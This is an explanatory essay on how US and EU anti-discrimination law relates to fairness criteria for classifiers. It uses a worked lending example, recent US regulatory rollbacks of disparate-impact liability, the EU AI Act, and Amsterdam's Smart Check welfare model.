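President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the order left this statute in place. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which Griggs interpreted, covers jobs and not loans, so applying the employment steps to the lender is an analogy. It is useful because the lender's numbers bear on each step.

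### Step one: is there a disparity?

The lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B, so B's approval rate is 43% of A's. US federal agencies apply a four-fifths rule to such ratios in hiring and other employment decisions, set out in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 80%, the lender would have to approve 560 people in B or cut its approvals in A to 375.

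This step resembles statistical parity, but the guideline allows a sizeable gap, and failing to meet it proves much less than computer scientists tend to assume. Chien and colleagues report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment rules, calls the ratio "merely a rule of thumb". They also write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in Griggs, which cannot be right, because the rule did not yet exist. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

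The ratio does not reflect sample size. If the lender had only ten applicants in each group and approved seven and three, the ratio would still be 0.43, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. Courts therefore usually look for a disparity that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of A and 90% of B passes easily, with a ratio of 0.92, even though it refuses people in B five times as often.

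The claimant also has to connect the gap to a particular practice. Investigators often use regressions that control for legitimate business factors, and the choice of controls can decide the result. New York's financial regulator examined complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women and found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could explain each decision the regulator reviewed with factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Our lender could similarly explain its decisions with the score. It approves people with the same score at the same rate in both groups, so controlling for the score removes the entire gap. Whether a court should control for the score depends on whether the score is a legitimate basis for lending, which the second step addresses.

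Equal opportunity also has a rough counterpart in discrimination law. When a job needs special skills, US courts compare the people an employer hired with the qualified people available, not with the whole population. But the courts define qualified people by their training or experience, while equal opportunity defines them by what they would go on to do.

### Step two: does the practice serve a real need?

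The lender defends its score on the grounds that it predicts repayment. High scorers are four times as likely to repay as low scorers, and the correlation between score and repayment is 0.6. Duke Power lacked this kind of evidence, which psychologists call predictive validity.

Calibration and predictive parity are related to validity but distinct from it. For example, a score that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated but useless for choosing among the group's members. A score can also be valid but badly calibrated if it ranks people well but overstates everyone's chances.

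Validity also depends on the label. Massachusetts renters sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, objecting that its score relied on credit history even for people whose housing vouchers guaranteed the landlord's monthly rent. A credit score may predict missed credit-card payments very well but be of little use in predicting whether a landlord will receive rent that the government is paying. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scored voucher holders, so no court ruled on the point.

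Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to build the second step into a measurement. They created 60,800 artificial résumés that match US population statistics and had eight AI models score them for five occupations. They then split the effect of race or sex on the score into a "business-necessity" path, through education and experience, and a "redlining" path, through names and addresses. This split can reveal discrimination that a comparison of averages would miss. For example, if a model gave a group five extra points for its members' experience and took away five because of their names, the average gap would be zero.

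The method still requires someone to decide which traits belong on which path, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They count education as job-related. Duke Power made the same claim about its diploma requirement and lost its case because it had no evidence that the claim was true.

### Step three: is there a less discriminatory alternative?

Even a valid practice can be unlawful if another would serve the same purpose with less harm. The lender's possible policies, most of them from earlier examples, show what kind of alternative a claimant would need to find.

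| Policy | Loans in A and B | Selection ratio | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode scores | 800 and 200 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Individual scores | 700 and 300 | 0.43 | 400 |
| Individual scores plus rent records | 700 and 450 | 0.64 | 460, before the cost of the records |
| Equalised odds | 550 and 450 | 0.82 | 130 |
| Equal approval rates | 500 and 500 | 1.00 | 40 |

A lender that used postcode scores could probably pass the second step, because postcodes predict repayment. It should fail the third, because it would earn more with individual scores, which would also narrow the gap.

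A lender that already uses individual scores is vulnerable to a claimant who can show that rent records exist and cost less than 60. Once the lender adopts those records, its ratio of 0.64 still misses the four-fifths guideline, but it may face no further liability. The equalised-odds policy would satisfy the guideline but cost the lender two thirds of its original profit, so a claimant could hardly present it as an alternative that serves the lender's needs. It is less clear how much extra cost an institution must accept at this step.

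For a classifier, the third step becomes a search among models. Many models can be about equally accurate yet work quite differently inside, which researchers call the "Rashomon effect" after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. Some of these models produce smaller disparities than others. A lawsuit against the insurer State Farm similarly raises the question of whether "substantially equally or more valid" ways of processing claims would reduce the impact on Black policyholders. Chien and colleagues think such alternatives are likely to exist in many cases, but note that investigators lack efficient ways to find them. Finding them is even harder for a claimant without access to the company's data.

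| Legal issue | Closest technical counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Leaving group membership out of the classifier | A court can look at the reason for choosing a stand-in |
| Disparity (step one) | Statistical parity | A gap requires an explanation and may be lawful |
| Business necessity (step two) | Predictive validity | The outcome predicted must itself matter to the job or loan |
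| Less discriminatory alternative (step three) | A search among models of similar accuracy | Somebody has to prove that the alternative is practical |

US law therefore requires a lender to justify a rule that produces a gap, but does not set parity as a target. If the justification is good, the gap can remain. The main objection is that the threat of a lawsuit can turn the four-fifths guideline into a target anyway. A lender that wanted to stay out of court could reach four fifths most cheaply by turning away 325 good prospects in A, at a cost of 130, without making any more loans in B. It would be doing so to avoid the expense of litigation, not because Griggs requires it.

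### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

European Union law has a similar pair of concepts, described in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026). Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on a protected ground such as ethnic origin or sex, than another person in a comparable situation "is, has been or would be treated". Because of the words "would be", a claimant doesn't need to find a real person who was treated better. Like Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness, the definition is comparative and doesn't specify which differences make two people's situations no longer comparable. An institution can defend direct discrimination only under a specific exception in the legislation, not by showing that it was useful.

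Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule passes a proportionality test, meaning that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and the lender's score is an appropriate means because it predicts repayment. Necessity is harder to show, because the lender could have used rent records.

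In the US, the claimant would have to find those records. Under the EU's directive on racial equality, once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. The lender would therefore have to explain why a less harmful method would not be enough. In a dispute about a complicated model, where the company holds all the data, this difference in the burden of proof could matter more than any difference in the definitions.

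EU law also has no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. Grazioso and colleagues stress that a statistical disparity can shift the burden of proof without amounting to discrimination, and that courts decide case by case whether a disadvantage is "particular" and whether it is justified.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and found no consistent threshold for disadvantage and no single way of measuring it. Judges decide which groups to compare, which population to draw them from, how serious the harm is and which evidence to accept, and their answers vary from case to case. A company could not replace that process with a metric in its software, because the metric would have to contain answers that judges give only after hearing the dispute.

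They still thought statistics could help, and proposed conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point. It compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals. For the lender, group B accounts for 70% of refusals and 30% of approvals. One then repeats the comparison among people alike in some legitimate respect, such as income. Conditioning on the lender's score again makes the gap disappear, so the measure can't show whether conditioning on the score was legitimate. Grazioso and colleagues liken the choice of conditioning variable to the legal test of justification, and warn that conditioning on a proxy may hide a disparity.

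### Discrimination that pays

Economists classify discrimination by its motive. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treated it as a taste. A prejudiced employer acts as if hiring from a group carried an extra cost, and will give up money to avoid hiring from that group. The lender expects to earn 0.4 on each high scorer. If its manager's dislike of B is equivalent to a cost above 0.4 per loan, he refuses all 300 high scorers in B and gives up 120 in expected profit. A rival without the prejudice can make those loans and earn that profit, so Becker thought competition would tend to weaken this kind of discrimination.

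Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described another kind in the early 1970s, which needs no prejudice. Suppose the lender has only a rough test of each person's chance of repaying. The best estimate then combines the test result with the average for the person's group:

estimate = k × test result + (1 − k) × group average

The weight k on the test result is larger when the test is more reliable. If k is one half, a test result of 0.8 becomes an estimate of 0.71 for an applicant in group A, where the average is 0.62, and 0.59 for an applicant in group B, where the average is 0.38. The cut-off is two thirds, so the lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, although their test results are identical. This is statistical discrimination. It can be accurate on average and it raises profits, so competition does not remove it.

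If the groups are races, it is also disparate treatment. US employment law makes no exception for employers who use race because it is informative. Profit and accuracy can justify a neutral rule at the second step of a disparate-impact case, but not sorting people by race.

The outcome test described earlier can expose a manager who holds group B to a higher standard, but it would miss statistical discrimination. A lender that discriminates statistically holds both groups to the same estimated risk, so the marginal borrowers in each group repay equally often and the lender passes the test. Disparate impact differs even more from the economic categories, because it can apply to a lender who neither dislikes anyone nor uses group averages.

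Arrow's version of the theory gives one reason to forbid an accurate inference from group averages. If employers expect less of a group, its members gain less from acquiring skills, so fewer of them do, and the employers' expectation comes true. The inference then helps produce the average that makes it accurate. A second reason is that the applicant in B is treated worse because other people defaulted. However, a ban would not necessarily help the applicants in B. A lender that may not use group averages will rely more on its other information, and applicants with poor test results may do no better.

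### Compounding past injustice

Hellman offers a reason for concern that applies even when the data are accurate and nobody uses group membership. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a bank's algorithm gives Black applicants lower scores on average because they have less wealth and income. If that difference results from earlier discrimination, then by acting on the scores the bank extends the injustice into a new area of people's lives. Hellman holds that the bank therefore has a moral reason not to act on them, though other reasons can outweigh it. Benjamin Eidelson reaches a similar conclusion by considering consequences. He argues that inequality along racial lines does harm, so banks should be concerned about perpetuating it.

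Hellman's reason differs from the one behind equal opportunity, which concerns the 140 people in B who would repay but don't get a loan. Hers applies to everyone whose low score results from injustice, possibly including many of the 560 who would default. The standard criteria don't depend on how the scores came about, so they can't show whether injustice caused a low score.

What the lender should do is less clear. A loan to someone with a 20% chance of repaying will probably end in default, which would also compound the earlier injustice. Hellman's argument therefore supports collecting rent records, or lending smaller amounts on easier terms, more than it supports approving low scorers for loans of the usual size. The lender could also object that it did not cause the injustice and should not have to pay for it. Hellman would reply that the reason to avoid compounding injustice applies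 to anyone who deals with the victims, though how much it weighs against the lender's costs is a matter of judgement.

The Griggs decision partly reflects this idea, since the Court held that neutral tests may not "freeze" the effects of an employer's earlier discrimination. But the business-necessity defence limits the principle, because an employer may keep using a requirement that passes on past injustice if it relates to the job. Wachter and colleagues, in a later article on bias preservation, make the same criticism of the fairness criteria. Perfect prediction always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, so a classifier can meet these criteria while reproducing any inequality in the recorded labels. Wachter and colleagues therefore consider such criteria a poor fit for EU law, which aims to reduce existing inequality as well as avoid adding to it.

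### Insurance and actuarial fairness

Insurance shows the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment clearly because insurers classify people by risk. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the expected cost of the customer's claims. Suppose men cost a car insurer $600 a year on average and women $400. Charging each sex its own average is actuarially fair. Charging everyone $500 makes women pay $100 more than their average cost and men $100 less. But under separate prices, a careful man pays $200 more than a woman with the same driving record because men cost more on average.

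US and EU courts have favored equal treatment in such cases. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used to make female employees pay about 15% more into its pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. Nobody disputed the averages, but the Court reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women, effective December 2012.

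Actuarial fairness is in effect calibration applied to prices. Its weakness, like calibration's, is that it does not determine which facts an insurer should use. An insurer that knows only customers' ages and one that also knows their mileage can both charge premiums that match average costs, yet quote the same person very different prices. Insurers defend finer classification by arguing that careful people should not subsidise risky ones, and that low-risk customers may leave if the price is too high for them. The second argument is weaker where the law requires every driver to have insurance.

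A pricing formula that leaves out race or sex may still use proxies for them. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois with two tests similar to those that regulators use in Colorado and New York. All 34 insurers failed the test that compares premiums between areas with similar risk. Premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk.

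The other test checks for proxies by estimating how much a rating factor affects the premium, first without race in the regression and then with it. If the estimate shifts, the factor was partly standing in for race. The standard formula for testing such shifts flagged none of the insurers. Huang and Hooker showed that this formula exaggerates the uncertainty here, because it treats the two estimates as independent when both come from the same fixed set of prices. With the correct formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to matter for 16.

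The data describe areas, not individual drivers, and Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any company. An insurer could also argue that the risk measure omits some real costs. But if the measure is adequate, actuarial fairness does not justify the extra $34 to $158, because it requires customers of equal risk to pay the same.

A premium that passes the test is a harder case. The test compares areas of similar risk, so it allows any price difference that risk explains. If a minority neighbourhood has more accidents because the city neglected its roads for decades, the insurer can charge residents there more and still pass. Hellman's reason against compounding injustice would also count against that premium, even though the premium is actuarially fair.

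## Does current law require, allow or forbid adjusting a classifier to meet a criterion?

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires a lender to meet any of the criteria. US law mostly forbids giving each group its own cut-off, which is the simplest way to meet one. Lawyers disagree about less direct methods, such as using data on group membership to choose between models, and in 2026 the US government took a much stricter view of these methods too.

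The difficulty is that the lender can hardly equalise its rates without looking at applicants' groups. Suppose it uses only the score, and approves a share p of high scorers and a share q of low scorers in both groups. Among people who would repay, 90.3% score 0.8 in A and 63.2% do in B, so equal opportunity requires

0.903p + 0.097q = 0.632p + 0.368q

This holds only if p = q, which means ignoring the score. Statistical parity has the same consequence.

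The equalised-odds policy described earlier gets round this by using group membership. An applicant who scores 0.8 is certain to get a loan in B but has a 79% chance in A. One who scores 0.2 has a 21% chance in B and none in A. The 150 high scorers in A whom the lender turns away could say that they would have got loans in B. If the groups are races or sexes, treating applicants differently in this way is disparate treatment, even if the lender meant well.

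### Separate cut-offs and adjusted scores

In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act banned a practice from the 1980s, when the federal employment service ranked many job-seekers on an aptitude test against others of their own racial group and gave employers the resulting percentiles. Two applicants with the same percentile could have quite different raw scores.

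For employment tests, the ban rules out the separate cut-offs that Su, Petersen, and Hardt and colleagues proposed. It is less clear whether a score that software computes from a résumé counts as an employment test. The general ban on disparate treatment would probably cover a race-based adjustment anyway.

Credit law has no matching clause about scores, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans creditors from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits. Setting a higher cut-off for one race plainly violates it. The Act makes an exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which are for lending to a disadvantaged class of people. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a rule in force since 21 July 2026 stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.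 These programmes had been a bank's clearest lawful way to lend to people in B whom it would refuse under its ordinary standards. The terms for non-profit programmes have not changed.

### *Ricci* and the admissions ruling

New Haven, Connecticut, tested its firefighters for promotion in 2003. White candidates did much better than others, and no Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could have justified doing so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and a gap in pass rates was not enough.

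An employer that runs a model on real applicants, dislikes the racial mix of the results and switches to another model is in much the same position as New Haven. It is still unsettled whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, emphasises in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

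In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires an institution to have a compelling purpose and to tailor its use of race narrowly to that purpose. The Court found the universities' aims, such as the educational benefits of diversity, too vague to measure. It also reasoned that because places were limited, favouring some applicants because of race disadvantaged others.

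That decision applied the Constitution and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds, so it does not directly govern a private lender. But it makes racial parity very hard for a public body to defend as a goal. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an institution may still use race to remedy specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination. A general history of exclusion from credit, such as group B might have, would not qualify.

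### Using group data to design the model

A lender can instead use group data to check how several possible models affect each group, then apply one model with one cut-off to everybody. An applicant's own group then plays no part in the decision about them.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that much of the adjustment made to meet a fairness criterion is lawful and needs no special justification. In *Ricci* the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven erred because it discarded the results after candidates had prepared for a known test and taken it. Loan applicants have not prepared in this way for a model that the lender has yet to adopt. There is also usually no single correct model, since different labels, features and training data produce different rankings. An applicant who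 does worse under the chosen model has therefore not lost a loan that was already theirs.

Hellman goes further and would sometimes let the algorithm itself use group membership, but only to decide which other facts to rely on. Suppose frequent changes of address predict default in group A but not in group B. A model that knew applicants' groups could count moves against people in A only. Hellman argues that this need not be disparate treatment, because the lender holds everyone to the same standard and uses group membership to read the evidence correctly. She points out that courts don't treat every official use of race as suspect. For example, police may act on a witness's description of an offender's race.

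Her position is riskier than Kim's. Someone in A who has moved often would get a lower score than someone in B with an identical file, and could argue that the only reason was their group. The 1978 ruling on women's pension contributions showed that accuracy is not a general defence.

| Adjustment | Does an applicant's group affect their own result? | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, or random approvals and refusals by group | Yes | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
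| One cut-off, but some features count differently for each group | Yes | Doubtful, though Hellman defends some cases |
| One model for everyone, chosen partly because it narrows a gap | No | Lawful on Kim's view, contested by the Justice Department |
| Checking a model's results by group | No | Generally lawful |

The rent records described earlier belong in the third row only if the lender asks everyone for them. If it collects them only for B, low scorers in A lose a chance at a loan because of their group. If it asks everyone, and the records are as informative in A as in B, it would identify about 64 of A's 300 low scorers as good risks, along with the 150 in B. The true positive rates would be 99% and 95%, so the gap would shrink from 27 points to about four. The lender would still use a single cut-off, and nobody would lose a loan.

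Even this could be challenged under the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a neutral action counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, the victims are members of the group who are "balanced down". If the lender can fund every good risk, A has no such victims. But suppose it has money for only 1,000 loans and draws lots among the 1,214 applicants who now score 0.8. A's original high scorers, who used to be certain of a loan, would have an 82% chance. One who missed out could sue, and the case would depend on why the lender wanted the records. A lender that had written in its files about finding good borrowers would be safer than one that had written about B's share of loans.

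This view is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, which the Office of Legal Counsel accepts. An employer that adopted a less discriminatory practice because it had a smaller racial effect would seem to be doing what the Office elsewhere calls discrimination.

A lender may also lack the data to check its results for racial gaps. Outside mortgages, US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* criticises this method, citing complaints of high error rates for minorities. The criticism is fair, but without such estimates many lenders could not measure a racial gap.

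### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral rules with a racial purpose. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the school district began to consider poverty levels at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students, who were concentrated in richer schools, fell. Parents sued in 2020, claiming that the district had designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students. The district later replaced its entrance exam with a lottery for pupils who do well enough on standardised tests. Pupils at richer schools need a higher score to enter the lottery, but the required score does not depend on a pupil's race.

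The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were still doing well compared with their share of applicants. The parents object that, under this benchmark, a government could set racial targets and meet them without facing "even an inquiry into discriminatory intent". The district calls its policy a colourblind lottery. The question for the justices is whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

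Whether an adjustment harms a group depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. In the running example, A supplies half of the applicants and gets 70% of the loans. Suppose the lender adopts a neutral rule, such as a lower cut-off in poor postcodes, and A now gets 550 loans and B gets 450. A has suffered no harm relative to its share of applicants, because it still gets 55% of the loans, but it has lost 150 loans relative to the earlier policy.

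Each benchmark depends on which starting point is taken as neutral. Under the first, it is statistical parity, so the lender could move to 500 loans in each group before A had a complaint. Under the second, it is the old policy, however bad that was. If a lender gave up the discriminatory postcode scores described earlier, A's loans would fall from 800 to 700, and ending the discrimination against B would count as harming A. A court could instead ask what the institution would have done without any racial purpose, which seems closer to the real question but is much harder to prove.

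In 2024 the Court declined to hear a similar case about a Virginia high school, and it had not decided this one by early December 2026. A win for the parents would revive their lawsuit, but they would still have to prove the district's intent. The ruling would concern a public school system, not a private lender, but it could expose public bodies to lawsuits over many adjustments that use neutral traits to narrow a racial gap.

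### The US retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact liability comes closer than any other part of US law to requiring an adjustment, because an institution can lose a case by refusing a less discriminatory alternative. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Most of the regulatory changes followed in 2026.

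| Date | Body | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations |
| 9 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel | Called the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional |
| 11 June 2026 | Transport department | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations |
| 2 July 2026 | Labor department | Did the same |
| 21 July 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Its rule ending disparate impact in credit regulation took effect |
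| 24 July 2026 | Education and health departments | Removed disparate impact from their Title VI regulations |
| 7 August 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Said it would bring no more disparate-impact claims |

The credit rule matters most for the lender. Since 1977, federal regulation had stated that Congress intended the approach of *Griggs* to apply to credit. The new text denies this, according to the National Consumer Law Center. A neutral criterion now breaks the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or hurt people because of a protected trait. A bank that scores people by postcode in order to exclude Black applicants is still liable, but an inexperienced designer who produces exactly the same scores by leaving out useful variables is not.

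The Title VI changes cover recipients of federal money, including schools, hospitals and transport agencies. The Department of Transportation (2026) removed wording that had banned methods with a discriminatory "effect", along with provisions on affirmative action. The labor department has its own version of the change (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026). The education and health rules took effect without public comment (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026; LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). Lawyers expect court challenges to the education rule (Mitropoulos and Hildonen, *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, 2026).

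These rules have a large practical effect because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. Once an agency stops enforcing those regulations, nobody else can do so under that statute. The racial gap in the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness could arise without anyone intending it, so a hospital using such a tool would now face little legal risk under Title VI. HHS, the federal health department, will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

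The FTC also modified three settlements from the Biden administration, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The EEOC has moved more slowly on its 1978 selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that its proposal to withdraw them went to the White House for review in October 2026. The government's regulatory agenda projected that the withdrawal would become final in November and take effect in January 2027. National Law Review notes that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. On 29 October the EEOC also revoked its guidance on using arrest and conviction records in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

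### What survives

Neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue employers over it. Disparate-impact claims can also still be brought under the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, although Crowell & Moring expects defendants to borrow the opinion's arguments (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

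Whether a borrower can bring a disparate-impact claim depends largely on what the loan is for. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other credit secured on a home, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under it still stands. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the decision. A claim over a refused car loan or credit card is harder to bring, because the borrower would have to persuade a court that the consumer bureau has misread the credit statute. A court could agree, because since 2024 courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

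Fair-housing groups sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the credit rule, arguing that it contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

State law is the other main source of protection. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit-discrimination laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A lender operating nationally may still have to search for less discriminatory models, even if no federal agency asks it to.

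### The government's reasons and the replies

Officials argue that disparate-impact liability leads institutions to discriminate, because almost every requirement affects some group more than another and an institution can reliably protect itself only by making its results proportionate. The FTC adds that gaps often have causes outside the institution, and that courts have long experience of exposing deliberate discrimination hidden behind neutral excuses. The Department of Education blames the doctrine for making race a factor in school discipline decisions.

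The lender's figures give this argument some support, since its cheapest way to meet the four-fifths rule was to turn away good prospects in group A. But the figures also show that a test of intent would miss the good borrowers in group B who are excluded by carelessly designed postcode scores. Those borrowers have a claim only under disparate impact.

Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly told ABC News that an unnecessary barrier can exclude people by race just as effectively as an explicit rule. The National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026) published a joint statement in which 60 organisations called for the education provisions to return. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's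 retreat because employers increasingly use AI tools that may contain biases. Her concern applies particularly well to classifiers, because a model can reproduce a bias in its training data without anyone intending it.

The two sides also disagree about how to read the statutes. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the government's Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, which implies a motive. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain phrases about effects that the credit statute lacks, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The National Consumer Law Center replies that congressional committees endorsed the *Griggs* approach for credit in the 1970s, and that Congress later amended the Act several times without rejecting it. The Office informally advised in 2018 that the broader reading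 was reasonable, but it now says the question has changed because courts look for the best reading, not merely a reasonable one.

The textual argument is fairly strong for credit and for Title VI. It is much weaker for Title VII, where Congress has expressly provided for disparate impact. For Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel relies on the Constitution and on a 2026 Supreme Court decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, that limited a voting-rights statute to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office would use disparate impact only to uncover probable intent, and would presume that aptitude tests and high-school diploma requirements are related to the job. The Court rejected both requirements in *Griggs*, even though it accepted that nobody had proved a discriminatory purpose. The Office replies that Duke Power's history of segregation made such a purpose likely,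 which may be true, but the Court gave a different reason for its decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates how developers build and test AI systems. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Act doesn't name a fairness criterion or set a permitted gap between groups, so providers still have to decide which disparities count as bias.

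These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring. The ordinary EU bans on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime.

The Act also deals with the problem of missing data. EU data-protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. They must then restrict access, keep the information from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. (Sex and age are not in the sensitive category,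 so ordinary data-protection rules cover them.)

A provider could rely on this permission to discover that many good borrowers in B have low scores, and then look for better evidence about them. The permission would not easily cover a separate cut-off for B, because the lender would have to know each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system. A separate cut-off would probably also be direct discrimination. EU law allows "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage, but within limits. In employment cases, the Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men if the employer still considers each candidate individually. It has rejected an automatic preference for less qualified candidates. If judges took the same approach to credit, a lender would struggle to defend approving low scorers in B while refusing high scorers in A.

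## What happens when an institution has to choose a criterion?

Since the law doesn't specify a fairness criterion, an institution that wants to test its classifier has to choose one. The city of Amsterdam did this for Smart Check, a classifier that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a measure, adjusted the model until the measure was nearly equal for two groups, and tried the model on real applicants in 2023. Gaps between groups reappeared, mostly in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

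### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Normally an Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to do the first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in which Dutch authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports this history, drawing on a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and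 the newspaper Trouw.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. A false positive here is someone the model flags for an investigation they didn't need. City staff had labelled the past cases by whether they were "investigation-worthy", rather than by whether there was fraud, and the city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation.

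### Four measures of the same decisions

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
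| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

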